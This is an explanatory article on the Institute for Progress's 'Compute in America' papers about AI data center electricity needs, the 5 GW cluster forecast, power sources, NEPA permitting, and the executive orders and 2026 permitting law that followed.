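# "Compute in America": the Institute for Progress's case for energy permitting as AI policy

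## The series, its authors and its argument

"Compute in America" is a series of three policy papers on AI's future electricity needs and how the US government could help to meet them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, published the papers between June 2024 and February 2025. "Compute" means the computation used to train or run AI models, and the hardware that supplies it. The authors argue that companies will build the largest AI training sites in the countries that can power them soonest, and that the United States may lose those sites because of slow permits and wary investors. They propose that the government offer faster permits and easier financing to companies that commit to stronger security.

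Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney launched the Institute for Progress (IFP) in January 2022. *Progress is a policy choice* (Stapp and Watney, 2022) describes its mission as accelerating scientific, technological and industrial progress "while safeguarding humanity's future". The staff work on infrastructure, emerging technology, biotechnology, high-skilled immigration and metascience, the study of how science is organized. According to IFP's *Team* page, they choose issues by asking whether success would matter, whether there is an opportunity now, and whether many other people are already working on the problem. They write reports, give briefings on Capitol Hill and provide technical help to federal agencies. Foundations fund the work, and IFP takes no donations from corporations or foreign governments. One funder, Open Philanthropy (2023), recommended grants of about $9.3 million over three years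 for general support.

### Publication history

IFP announced the series on June 10, 2024, with an overview, *Compute in America* (2024), that set three goals: build AI computing infrastructure in the United States, use next-generation energy technologies to do it, and speed up development of security technologies to protect the resulting AI models. In the overview, IFP promised a plan "over the coming weeks", but the full plan took almost eight months.

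Brian Potter, a former structural engineer who writes the newsletter *Construction Physics*, opened the series with *How to Build an AI Data Center* on June 20, 2024. Tim Fist, director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress (IFP), and Arnab Datta, its director of infrastructure policy, wrote the other two parts. IFP published their forecast of power needs, *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States*, on October 23, 2024, and their policy proposals, *Compute in America: A Policy Playbook*, on February 3, 2025.

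Citations often date the whole series to 2024, probably because the overview page still carries its original date although it now includes a summary of the later policy paper. The date matters because the government changed before the policy paper came out. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an executive order opening federal land to AI data centers, days before Donald Trump took office on January 20. Fist and Datta therefore addressed their policy paper to the Trump administration, listed what they saw as the gaps in Biden's order, and asked for a new one. Both later argued their case in interviews, including a joint one on ChinaTalk's *Energy* with Ben Della Rocca, who had led the White House work on the Biden order.

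The Institute for Progress (IFP) has continued to write about both permitting and AI. In October 2026 it published an explainer on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which it called "the most comprehensive permitting bill yet", and a week later a paper on how to widen America's AI lead over China.

### How a data center uses power

Potter's piece explains the engineering that the later parts build on. A data center is a building full of computers, stacked in cabinets called racks. One server in a rack might draw a few hundred watts, about a fifth of what a hair dryer uses. With tens of thousands of servers, a large data center today can need 100 megawatts (MW), or 100 million watts. Potter compares that with the demand of 75,000 homes, or of an electric arc furnace melting about 150 tons of steel an hour. Builders therefore describe a data center by its power draw more often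 than by its floor area.

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which the building must remove as fast as the power comes in. With air cooling, a 100 MW site has to move at least 12 million cubic feet of air a minute. Cooling also uses electricity, and engineers track the overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a site draws divided by the power that reaches its computers. In 2007 the average for large data centers was about 2.5, meaning each watt of computing needed another 1.5 watts for cooling and other losses. By 2024 the average was a little over 1.5, and Google and Meta had reached about 1.1.

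Those savings, along with more efficient chips, explain why the growth of the internet did not strain the grid. US data centers doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2007 and then held it flat for ten years, while worldwide internet traffic grew more than twentyfold. Skeptics of the AI power problem expect efficiency to limit electricity use again.

Potter gives two reasons to doubt the skeptics' view that efficiency gains will keep electricity demand flat. First, the easy savings are gone. Lowering a site's PUE from 2.5 to 1.1 cuts its total consumption by more than half for the same computing, but going from 1.1 to a perfect 1.0 would cut it by only about 9%. Second, demand for computing is growing faster. Internet traffic took a decade to grow by a factor of 20, whereas the computation behind leading AI models was growing four- to sevenfold every year. Potter does not give a firm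 national total, but expects demand to fall between the skeptics' forecast and the most alarming projections.

He has less doubt about individual sites. A rack in an ordinary data center uses 5 to 10 kilowatts. A rack of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard AI hardware of 2023 and 2024, can use more than 40, and a rack of the GB200 chips that followed uses 120. Conventional air cooling can handle only around 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, or perhaps 50 with extra equipment, so AI pushes builders toward liquid cooling and buildings designed for it from the start. More efficient chips do not ease the local problem if companies pack more of them into each rack.

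Potter also notes that a company can build a data center in one to two years, while utilities plan power lines and plants to last for decades and hesitate to build them for a customer who may leave sooner. By mid-2024, the availability of power already determined where many data centers went. Ireland had stopped new ones around Dublin until 2028, and Singapore had paused construction from 2019 to 2022.

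### Clusters, grids and permits

The two later papers use a few terms from computing, energy and environmental law. A cluster is a group of connected AI chips working on one task. It can fill part of a building or span several sites. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model on 55,000 chips spread over more than one data center. Fist and Datta's October 2024 paper focuses on the cluster because a company training a model needs all of its chips, and the power for them, at the same time.

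Power at this scale comes in megawatts and gigawatts (GW). OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on a cluster drawing about 30 MW. A gigawatt is 1,000 MW, about the output of one large nuclear reactor, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* equates it with the average electricity use of Seattle. Five gigawatts, the figure at the center of the series, is roughly what New York City uses, by the comparison in Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*

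Firm power is electricity available around the clock. A nuclear plant provides it, as does a solar farm with enough battery storage. Data center owners want firm power because their chips are expensive. Fist and Datta put the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 for each H100 chip it holds, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life, and the electricity to run that chip at about $550 a year. At those prices, an owner loses far more by leaving the chip idle overnight than by paying extra for firm power.

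A company can get such power to a site either by connecting to the public grid or by generating electricity on its own premises. The industry calls the second option behind-the-meter power because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. Elon Musk's company xAI started up a data center in Tennessee with around 14 modular gas turbines on site. Many sites combine the two sources. According to Epoch AI, the plan for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was to begin with on-site gas and add a grid connection later.

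On-site generation is attractive because it avoids the wait to connect to the grid. Anyone who proposes a power plant for the grid must first apply to the grid operator, which studies what new equipment the connection would require and assigns the cost. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) defines the interconnection queue as the list of projects going through these studies. When Fist and Datta wrote in 2024, the queue held close to 12,000 projects, with 1,570 GW of generators and 1,030 GW of storage. The generators alone exceeded the combined capacity of all existing US power plants, but developers typically withdraw more than 70% of their projects, often because of the delay or the cost of new transmission. After record withdrawals in 2025, the queue had shrunk to 1,919 GW by the end of June 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026).

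Federal environmental review can add a further wait. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before they approve it. Leasing federal land or lending federal money to a project counts as a major action. Della Rocca said in the ChinaTalk interview that a company building on federal land avoids many state and local land-use permits but needs more federal ones.

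A flowchart in the Council on Environmental Quality's *The NEPA Process* (2026) sets out the steps of the procedure. If the effects are likely to be minor or are not yet known, the agency writes an environmental assessment, which the law limits to one year and 75 pages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act*. If the agency expects significant effects, it must prepare a much fuller environmental impact statement. Fist and Datta illustrate the burden with a company that wants a federal loan for a small nuclear reactor. The company has to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design, siting and licensing before it receives any of the loan, because the government cannot pay out until the NEPA review is complete.

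An agency can skip both documents when a categorical exclusion applies, meaning that the project belongs to a class of actions the agency has found normally have no significant effects. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* gives routine maintenance as an example. Exclusions are common, and covered more than 99.5% of federal highway projects in fiscal year 2022. NEPA only prescribes a procedure, and an excluded project must still comply with statutes that set actual limits, such as the Clean Water Act.

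### The five premises

The authors never lay out their case as a formal argument, but it comes down to five claims.

1. **Training the most advanced models will need clusters of about 5 GW by around 2030.** Fist and Datta infer this from the growth of training computation, roughly fivefold a year, and from what AI companies have said they plan to build.

2. **US power supply will not grow fast enough, so the clusters will go abroad.** Other countries are already bidding for them. The data center company Scala pitched a campus of about 5 GW in Brazil in September 2024, and the Gulf states can offer both cheap energy and state investment funds to cover the construction costs.

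3. **Permits, grid connection and financing are what slow supply.** A new transmission line takes ten years on average. New kinds of plant, such as advanced geothermal wells and small reactors, face a further difficulty that Fist and Datta call the cost of uncertainty: when investors cannot predict a project's permits, technology or timing, they demand a higher return or stay away.

4. **The executive branch can speed these things up.** It can do so with powers it already has, including control of federal land, new categorical exclusions, and the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president prioritize orders and finance production for national defense.

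5. **The help should be conditional on security.** A company that spends heavily on protecting its models from foreign spies may fall behind rivals that do not. Faster access to power is valuable enough, in the authors' view, to make the spending worthwhile for everyone.

Fist and Datta propose Special Compute Zones, where clusters of at least 5 GW would get fast permits and financing in return for security commitments. The fifth claim is independent of the other four. A reader could accept that America needs power quickly but see no reason to attach conditions, or could want secure data centers without caring how fast they are built. In the March 2025 interview by Frazier, Fist and colleagues, *Tim Fist and Arnab Datta on the Race to Build AI Infrastructure*, Fist presented the link between speed and security as the core of the proposal.

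### Why build in America

In October 2024, Fist and Datta gave three reasons why Washington should care if AI clusters are built in places like Brazil or Abu Dhabi. The first is economic. They expect the firms with access to the largest clusters to capture much of the value that AI creates, and doubt that America can keep its lead if it cannot build them. The second is oversight. The US government is less likely to have a say in how companies develop the most powerful models, or in who gets to use their dangerous capabilities, if the training happens in another country. The third is security. US intelligence agencies have more resources and expertise than their counterparts elsewhere, and have the authority to respond to cyberattacks on assets on American soil.

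These reasons apply mainly to training. The authors expect data centers that serve finished models to stay near their users, whereas a training cluster can go wherever there is land, power, hardware and skilled staff. They add that American firms had developed around 70% of the models that set a new record for training computation since 2020. This figure is based on the location of the developers, not of their chips.

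The emphasis shifted after the change of government. The summary of the February 2025 playbook lists only two large advantages of building at home, economic benefits and protection against theft. Oversight of AI development, which had its own heading four months earlier, gets one sentence in the body of the paper.

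## Will AI need 5-gigawatt clusters, and is power the limit?

Fist and Datta's first two claims, about 5 GW clusters and a shortage of American power, are forecasts. Readers can check the arithmetic behind both, and by late 2026 they could also compare the forecasts with what companies had built.

### Where the 5 GW figure comes from

When the Institute for Progress published "Compute in America" in October 2024, the computation used to train leading AI models had grown about fivefold a year for 15 years. A developer can achieve some of that growth without a faster cluster, by running the chips for longer or by using more of their theoretical peak speed. OpenAI did both with GPT-4. According to the paper, GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, but its cluster was only six times as fast. Training lasted 95 days instead of 15, and the chips reached 33% of their peak speed instead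 of 20%.

Neither method can go much further. Perfect use of the chips, which is close to impossible, would shrink the cluster needed by a factor of 2.5. Longer runs would shrink it by at most another factor of 4.4, because beyond about 14 months a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. The combined factor of 11 would offset about 18 months of growth in computing needs, which rise fivefold a year (5^1.5 ≈ 11). After that, developers need bigger clusters or better chips.

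This shows that clusters must grow, but not that they must reach 5 GW. Fist and Datta took that figure from company plans, chiefly a reported Microsoft and OpenAI plan for a 5 GW supercomputer as early as 2028, and judged it consistent with the trend.

The fit depends heavily on the growth rate. GPT-4 used about 30 MW in 2023, and seven years of fivefold annual growth would multiply its computation by 78,000. The savings above would cut the power needed by a factor of 11, and better chips would cut it by about another factor of 10, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by 40% a year. The result is 20 GW in 2030, or only 4 GW if growth is fourfold. A simpler method also gives about 4 GW. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that training power doubles each year, and seven doublings of 30 MW make 3.8 GW. A cluster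 of several gigawatts by 2030 is therefore a reasonable forecast, but the 5 GW figure is not precise.

The chip count in "Compute in America" fits its power estimate less well. The paper predicts that a 5 GW cluster will hold about a million chips. By the figures in its appendix, an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt on average, or 1.3 with cooling and other overhead, so a million would need only 1.3 GW. Reaching 5 GW would take almost four million H100s, or chips that use more power, as newer ones do. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, estimates that OpenAI's Abilene site was running 100,000 GB200 chips on a little over 200 MW in December 2025. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, 5 GW would supply about 2.5 million chips.

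The growth in training runs could also slow. Fist and Datta calculated that a model in 2030 would need about 400 trillion words of training data, slightly more than all the public text they expected to exist, though they thought images, video and machine-generated data could fill the gap. A bigger challenge to the trend is that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about a sixth of the computation it used for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI estimates reproduced in *Power & grid demand*. Companies have still kept building larger sites, and they also need chips for experiments and for serving users.

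A 5 GW cluster does not have to be in one place. Fist and Datta expected the largest clusters to span several campuses, and in October 2025 Epoch AI outlined a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Its researchers thought developers would build multi-gigawatt sites before trying this. If distributed training works at this scale, there is less need for Special Compute Zones, which would concentrate 5 GW or more in one area.

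### Rebuilding the 130 GW forecast

Fist and Datta estimated the power that all AI data centers will need by counting chips. Manufacturers made about 4.8 million AI chips in 2023. Fist and Datta assumed that production would grow by 50% a year, as the chipmaker TSMC forecast, and that owners would retire a quarter of their chips each year. They put average power, including each chip's share of the server, at 1,020 watts for a graphics processor like Nvidia's and 277 watts for one of Google's own chips. Google's chips made up a fifth of the total, so the overall average is 871 watts. Cooling and other overhead add 30%.

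These inputs reproduce the published result. Start with 4.8 million chips, then each year add the new production and remove a quarter of the total. The world has 9 million chips at the end of 2024 and 123 million at the end of 2030, an increase of 114 million:

114 million × 0.871 kW × 1.3 ≈ 129 GW

Two other numbers in the paper are inconsistent with the 130 GW forecast. The main text has production reaching about 40 million chips a year by 2030, but 50% annual growth from 4.8 million leads to 82 million. If production reached only 40 million, the same method would give about 66 GW. "Compute in America" also says that AI demand could grow by up to 330% of the growth in US generation, which it puts at 30 GW, but 130 GW is 433% of 30 GW. Without the 30% for overhead, the forecast is 99 GW, which is 330% of 30 GW, so the paper's percentage probably leaves out overhead.

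Fist and Datta's headline uses the highest of the paper's five estimates. The chip count gives 105 GW if overhead falls from 30% to 5% by 2030. Figures from SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks individual data centers, imply growth of 90 GW by 2028, or 78 GW with the same fall in overhead. Goldman Sachs expected only about 20 GW by 2030, based on its forecasts of server shipments and efficiency gains.

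The high estimates have been more accurate so far. Epoch AI put the world's AI data center capacity at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. Fist and Datta's method gives 17 GW of average use at that point, or 21 GW with every chip at full power. Goldman Sachs has also moved toward the higher estimates. Its *Bridging the Gap* cites a possible 100 GW of added demand worldwide by 2030.

The comparison with American supply is much weaker. Comparing world demand with US growth can show that America could not host everything, but not how much would go abroad. Other countries would also have to find the power, and the paper has no matching forecast for Brazil or the Gulf. A better test would use America's share of the world's high-performance AI computing, which was around 75% in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Keeping that share would take about 98 GW under the highest forecast,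 far more than 30 GW, but only 15 GW under Goldman's original one.

The 30 GW figure comes from the Energy Information Administration's outlook for 2021, before the AI boom, when US electricity demand had barely grown for years. It is a forecast of what the country would build under those conditions, not of how much capacity power companies would add for customers willing to pay well above the usual price.

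### What constant power is worth

AI companies are willing to pay that much because an H100 costs its owner $11,250 a year in capital and only about $550 in electricity. In its February 2025 playbook, IFP derives the electricity figure from the chip's peak draw of 700 watts. Running the chip at 80% of that and adding 25% for overhead brings the average back to 700 watts, and at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour the annual bill is:

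0.7 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.09 = $552

That is 5% of the annual capital cost. This estimate is too low because it counts only the chip, not the rest of the server. Including the server power and overhead from the October 2024 paper raises the bill to about $1,045, or 9%.

The conclusion holds at either price. If a site had power for only half of each day, the capital cost per chip-hour of use would double from $1.28 to $2.57, while electricity costs about 12 cents an hour even on the higher estimate. The owner would do better to pay almost 12 times the normal price for power around the clock than to run the chips half the time.

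Getting power early therefore matters more than getting it cheaply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100 MW data center worth roughly $10 billion over its life. In their model, opening a year late cost a US site about $550 million, while doubling electricity prices cost $441 million. The model relies on public data and many debatable assumptions, and they trust its trends more than any single figure.

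These sums support Fist and Datta's emphasis on firm power and fast construction. They also weaken the claim that a shortage will push clusters abroad, because AI companies can afford power sources that are too expensive for almost anyone else.

### Which sources could be ready in time

Fist and Datta compared power sources that can run day and night, mainly by how long each takes to build. They favored generating power at the data center itself.

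| Source | Time to build | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Existing nuclear plants | Already running | Little capacity to spare |
| Natural gas | As little as three years for a large, efficient plant | Turbine shortages and carbon emissions |
| Advanced geothermal | About five years for 5 GW, in a hypothetical example | Nobody has shown it at large scale |
| Small modular reactors | 9 years for China's first and 11 for Russia's | No working US plant |
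| New large reactors | Under 7 years for most recent Chinese plants; over 14 for Plant Vogtle in Georgia | Cost and delay |

Existing reactors are the quickest option, and technology companies have already claimed some of their output. Amazon contracted for up to 960 MW from one plant, and opponents challenged the deal, arguing that it would raise other customers' costs. A new large reactor begun in 2024 would not have opened until around 2030, even if everything went well.

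That left gas as the main source for the next few years. IFP warned of turbine shortages too, citing reports that GE Vernova, the largest turbine maker, had sold out beyond 2030. Gas plants are also a financial risk, because they can take close to 20 years to pay for themselves, while the chips they power last about four. Each time the chips' owner replaces them, it can move to a site with cheaper power and leave the plant without a customer. Keeping open the 35 GW of old coal plants that owners planned to retire by the end of 2029 would avoid the wait for turbines, but coal pollutes far more than gas.

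"Compute in America" presents geothermal as the most promising source. Its example uses groups of three wells: one sends cold water into fractured hot rock, and two bring hot water back up to drive a generator. Each group can produce 10 MW, so 5 GW would take 500 groups, or 1,500 wells. Finding enough drillers should not be hard, because in the previous five years companies had drilled as many oil and gas wells in five shale regions as 130 GW of geothermal power would need. The technology is less certain. Fervo Energy's pilot plant in Nevada produces 3.5 MW, and the example calls for about 1,400 times as much from a single region.

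The October comparison left out solar farms with batteries, although developers can build solar quickly. In Texas, peak output from solar farms rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*.

### The case that power is not the limit

In August 2024, the Epoch AI study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* identified power as the constraint likely to bind first, ahead of chip production. By December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI were arguing in "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?" that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, took the opposite view that year in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, which treats electricity as the tightest constraint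 on American computing.

The willingness to pay is one reason to side with Ho and his colleagues. Another is that much of the grid sits idle most of the time, because utilities build it for the hottest and coldest days of the year. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) estimated how much new demand the existing grid could serve if new customers cut their use when it was under strain. They used hourly records from 22 grid areas that serve 95% of US peak demand to calculate how large a constant new load each area could add before total demand exceeded the peaks that planners had already prepared for.

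If data centers gave up 0.25% of their annual electricity use, the grid could take on 76 GW of them. That would rise to 98 GW at 0.5% and 126 GW at 1%. The study cites forecasts that data centers would add as much as 65 GW through 2029. Giving up 0.25% is equivalent to about 22 hours a year without power, but most of the cuts would be partial. The average cut would last 1.7 hours, and in nearly 90% of the affected hours the data centers could keep at least half of their supply.

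Leaving an H100 idle for 0.25% of the year wastes about $28 of capital cost, which is small compared with the benefit of connecting a year sooner. Many data centers could avoid even that loss by switching to on-site generators or moving work elsewhere.

Norris and colleagues did not model transmission limits or the time power plants need to start up and change output, and they warn against concluding that the country can manage without new plants and lines. Leaving out transmission limits matters most for a 5 GW cluster. The study found 18 GW of room at the 0.5% level in PJM, the grid that serves much of the Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, but that room is spread over the whole region, and the wires to any one site might carry only a fraction of it. A later report from the Nicholas Institute, the Duke center behind the study, found that flexible data centers would significantly reduce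 the need for new capacity over the next five to ten years, and that without flexibility most of the extra electricity might come from new gas plants.

### The build-out by late 2026

No site had reached 5 GW by late 2026, but the largest had passed 1 GW. In May, Tech Jacks Solutions reported an Epoch AI estimate of 1.1 GW for Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which the AI company Anthropic uses. By November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest. The largest site's power had been doubling every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, starting from New Carlisle, a site would reach 5 GW in the spring of 2028, so Fist and Datta's date of 2030 now looks conservative.

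Many companies generated their power on site with gas, as "Compute in America" had recommended. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (January 2026) reported that at least 12 manufacturers had orders exceeding 400 MW for US data centers. AI companies had also asked grid operators for connections totaling about 1,000 GW, many of them speculative, which slowed the process for everyone. Large turbines remained scarce, with a wait of about three years and manufacturers sold out until 2029 or 2030, according to Orrerie, an anonymous market analysis.

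The wider US grid was growing faster than Fist and Datta had assumed when they expected it to add about 5 GW of generation a year. Hacker News commenter epistasis used Energy Information Administration data to estimate that the solar farms planned for 2026 would produce 87 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 10 GW. New gas plants would add 6.3 GW of capacity, against 4.6 GW of retirements. China was still building far more, bringing over 400 GW onto its grid in one year compared with several dozen in the United States, according to Anthropic.

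The largest clusters have stayed in the United States despite the shortage. Every site that has ranked first for computing capacity in Epoch AI's data since August 2024 is there. In May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, with computing power equivalent to 760,000 H100s. A campus in Malaysia had the equivalent of 280,000, and one in Portugal had 32,000. OpenAI's Stargate project in the United Arab Emirates had no computing capacity running, though Epoch AI expected it to have the equivalent of 250,000 H100s by December and two million by 2028. Epoch AI tracks an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, so it could have missed some foreign sites, but probably not one large enough to rank first.

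Speed has helped America keep data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 22 in the Emirates, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Those estimates don't account for the war in Iran, which has disrupted Emirati ports and led Iran's military to threaten the Stargate site. They rank the United States second of ten countries by the value of a new data center, behind the Emirates. One more year of delay would drop it to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well.

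## Faster permits and financing: the proposals and what became law

Fist and Datta argue that a president can speed up permits, grid connections and financing without waiting for Congress. Congress later passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which Donald Trump signed on December 3, 2026 (Portuondo, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, Politico, 2026). The law differs a good deal from what the series proposed.

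### The cost of uncertainty

The cost of uncertainty, as IFP uses the term, comes from delays and overruns whose probability nobody can estimate, such as a lawsuit that might add one year or five. Investors can budget for a risk they can measure, but when costs are impossible to estimate, they raise their hurdle rate, the lowest return they will accept to fund a project. Banks may refuse to lend at all because they want predictable income.

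Cardinal-Hickory Creek, a power line of about 100 miles between Iowa and Wisconsin, shows how permits can create this cost. The regional grid operator approved it in 2011, when no investor could have predicted the sequence of events that followed. Federal agencies finished their environmental review around the start of 2020, but the route crossed a wildlife refuge on the Mississippi River, and conservation groups sued. A federal judge ruled against the crossing in 2022, an appeals court overturned that ruling in 2023, and the judge stopped work at the refuge again in March 2024, when the rest of the line was almost complete. The appeals court intervened again, and the line opened that September, 13 years after its approval.

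Fist and Datta's reactor developer cannot draw on a federal loan until the NEPA review ends and, in practice, until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its approval. Suppose the company spends $300 million on design and licensing before construction and then waits three years. If its investors want 15% a year, the wait costs 300 × (1.15³ − 1), or about $156 million. At a loan rate of 5%, it would cost $47 million. If the commission rejects the design, the investors also lose the original $300 million. The loan program is meant to share this kind of risk, but the developer can't draw on the loan until much of the risk has passed.

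Faster permits would not have saved every project. NuScale was the first company to win US approval for a small reactor design, and a group of Utah utilities planned to buy power from its first plant. According to IFP, the original agreement covered 26% of the output at $59 per megawatt-hour. (The paper misprints the unit as kilowatt-hours.) After material prices and interest rates rose, NuScale asked the utilities to buy 80% at $89. They pulled out in 2023, even though NuScale had an approved design and the Energy Department had promised the project up to about $1.4 billion.

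### Special Compute Zones and their legal basis

Fist and Datta want to reduce this uncertainty inside Special Compute Zones, their proposed regions for clusters of at least 5 GW. The zones would eventually hold tens to hundreds of gigawatts nationwide. IFP suggests putting them on federal land, where local governments have less control; at nuclear sites and closing coal plants that already have grid equipment; or above good geothermal rock.

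The proposals vary widely in how firm their legal basis is:

| Proposal | Intended effect | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| "AI data center czar" | One official coordinates agencies, land and security | Settled |
| Review of federal land and energy sites | Companies get a list of places to build | Settled, but leasing the land triggers NEPA |
| DPA priority orders | Suppliers fill orders for turbines, transformers and switchgear for data centers first | Clear power, though opponents could dispute the link to defense |
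| DPA loans "without regard" to other law | Projects skip or shorten environmental review | Untested |
| Emergency NEPA procedures | Agencies act before completing a normal review | Established for emergencies, doubtful for a building program lasting years |
| Categorical exclusions for early spending | Federal loans cover design and site studies before the full review ends | Well established for routine finance, less so for buying reactor parts |

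Priority orders would be the quickest to use, but they would mainly change who gets a turbine first, and other buyers, including utilities, would wait longer. Fist and Datta point out that the authority also covers components and raw materials, such as the steel in transformer cores, where it might ease the shortage itself.

The boldest proposal relies on Title III of the DPA, which permits lending "without regard to the limitations of existing law". IFP argues that these limitations likely include procedural requirements like NEPA's, and that the phrase might even let the federal government override local zoning. It concedes that DPA projects have needed NEPA reviews to date and that federal regulations require them. A court could decide that the phrase lifts only limits on lending, such as contracting rules, and not environmental requirements.

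Fist and Datta also expect judges to defer to the government on national security, citing *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, a 1981 Supreme Court case. That case is weak support for a commercial data center because it concerned a military secret, and companies usually announce their data centers in press releases. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store nuclear weapons at a site in Hawaii, and the Court held that it did not have to publish a review that would reveal its plans.

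Relying on untested law would also create the kind of uncertainty the zones are supposed to remove. Investors would have to bet billions of dollars on how a court will read the DPA, and a court loss halfway through construction could stop the project.

Categorical exclusions are a safer route. IFP cites Government Accountability Office figures showing that full impact statements took an average of 4.6 years in 2012, while exclusions at the Energy Department typically took a day or two. Fist and Datta propose that the department exclude spending with little physical effect, then release each loan in stages as the developer meets milestones. The Agriculture and Interior Departments already have exclusions for routine financing. The proposal suits design work well, but it is less suited to ordering reactor components years in advance, because opponents could argue that an agency that has paid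 for the parts has already decided to approve the reactor.

### How the law changed in 2025

Three weeks after the playbook came out, the White House Council on Environmental Quality published a rule withdrawing its NEPA regulations, which had guided every federal agency since the late 1970s. Fist and Datta had relied on those regulations for two of their ideas, using emergency procedures and keeping classified reviews secret. Agencies now follow their own procedures. Emergency reviews are still possible. In April 2025, the Interior Department announced that it would review many energy projects in 14 days, or about 28 for those with significant effects. The plan for categorical exclusions also survived, because Congress amended NEPA itself in 2023 to let one agency adopt another's exclusions.

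In May 2025 the Supreme Court made NEPA lawsuits harder to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had thrown out the railway's approval because the government had not fully studied the extra drilling and refining that the railway might cause. The justices ruled 8–0 that the government did not have to study the effects of separate projects and told courts to defer substantially to agencies on what a review should cover. They added that a flaw in a review is not necessarily a reason to cancel a project's approval.

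This ruling achieves part of what Fist and Datta wanted from the DPA. A developer with a completed review now has less to fear from a lawsuit, and does not need a court to accept a new theory about defense lending. But the ruling does not make agencies finish their reviews sooner, and it applies only to NEPA, whereas Cardinal-Hickory Creek was also challenged under the law that protects wildlife refuges.

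### Where federal permits do not matter

NEPA applies only when a federal agency acts, and most data centers don't need federal money, land or permits. Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026), in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*, report for Bloomberg that the vast majority are on private land, where developers need approval from state and local authorities. Data centers also need federal permits less often than they used to. Willson (2026), in *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping*, describes how a court ruling that narrowed the Clean Water Act let new projects move faster.

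The most serious objection to the third and fourth premises is that a company that builds on private land and burns gas on site may have no NEPA review to speed up. A zoning board, a state regulator, the utility or the wait for a turbine is more likely to delay it. Moving to a Special Compute Zone on federal land would reduce local control but make the project subject to NEPA, so some of the proposed shortcuts solve a problem that the zone itself creates.

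The objection is weaker for the power supply than for the data center. Nuclear reactors and interstate gas pipelines need federal approval wherever they are built, and power lines need it if they cross federal land. Much of the best geothermal rock is on Bureau of Land Management land. Federal permitting therefore matters most for the large, slow energy projects that a 5 GW cluster might need, and least for the gas-powered sites that companies have been building.

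### Two executive orders

Biden's order of January 14, 2025, told the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three sites each that they could lease to AI companies. Construction was supposed to start by the beginning of 2026, and the data centers were supposed to be fully running by the end of 2027. Fist and Datta welcomed the federal land but criticized the order for lacking a full plan for permits or the turbine shortage, requiring clean energy, and setting security terms that were too weak. IFP says the order required "exclusively clean energy", but the passage it quotes in a footnote is slightly looser, requiring companies to match their sites with new clean generation.

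Trump revoked that order on July 23, 2025, and issued one closer to the playbook on energy. It covered data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand, along with the gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants that supply them. Trump told agencies to look for categorical exclusions, offer federal land and consider loans, grants and purchase agreements. The order also made federal funding less likely to trigger NEPA review, by presuming that paying for less than half of a project does not by itself require one. If courts accept that presumption, it could help the reactor developer more than an exclusion for early spending would. The same week, the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centers.

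Trump's order did not invoke the DPA or create 5 GW zones. Its 100 MW threshold made ordinary large data centers eligible for help, as well as the giant training clusters that worried Fist and Datta.

### From the SPEED Act to BAAJA

Executive orders cannot change NEPA, and the next president can revoke them. The House tried to change the statute with the SPEED Act, which it passed 221–196 on December 18, 2025. The bill would have narrowed what agencies must study, shortened the time for filing lawsuits and limited judges' power to cancel permits. It would not have guaranteed permits. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* notes that completing a NEPA review does not automatically approve or reject a project.

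Eleven House Democrats voted for the bill, but Senate Democrats had the votes to block it. *Still Missing Pieces* (2025), a guide by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, named Sheldon Whitehouse, Martin Heinrich and Brian Schatz as the bill's main opponents. Whitehouse and Heinrich then paused negotiations because the administration was using the permit system to block offshore wind farms, according to the Institute for Progress's *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty* (2026). Democrats had little reason to agree to faster permits if a president could still cancel the projects they cared about.

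The talks later resumed, and Whitehouse and Heinrich wrote BAAJA with Republicans Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee. The four senators presented it on September 30, 2026 (Treisman 2026, *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill*, NPR). The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19 (Bennet 2026, *What does permitting reform have to do with housing?*), and the House passed it 249–176 on December 1.

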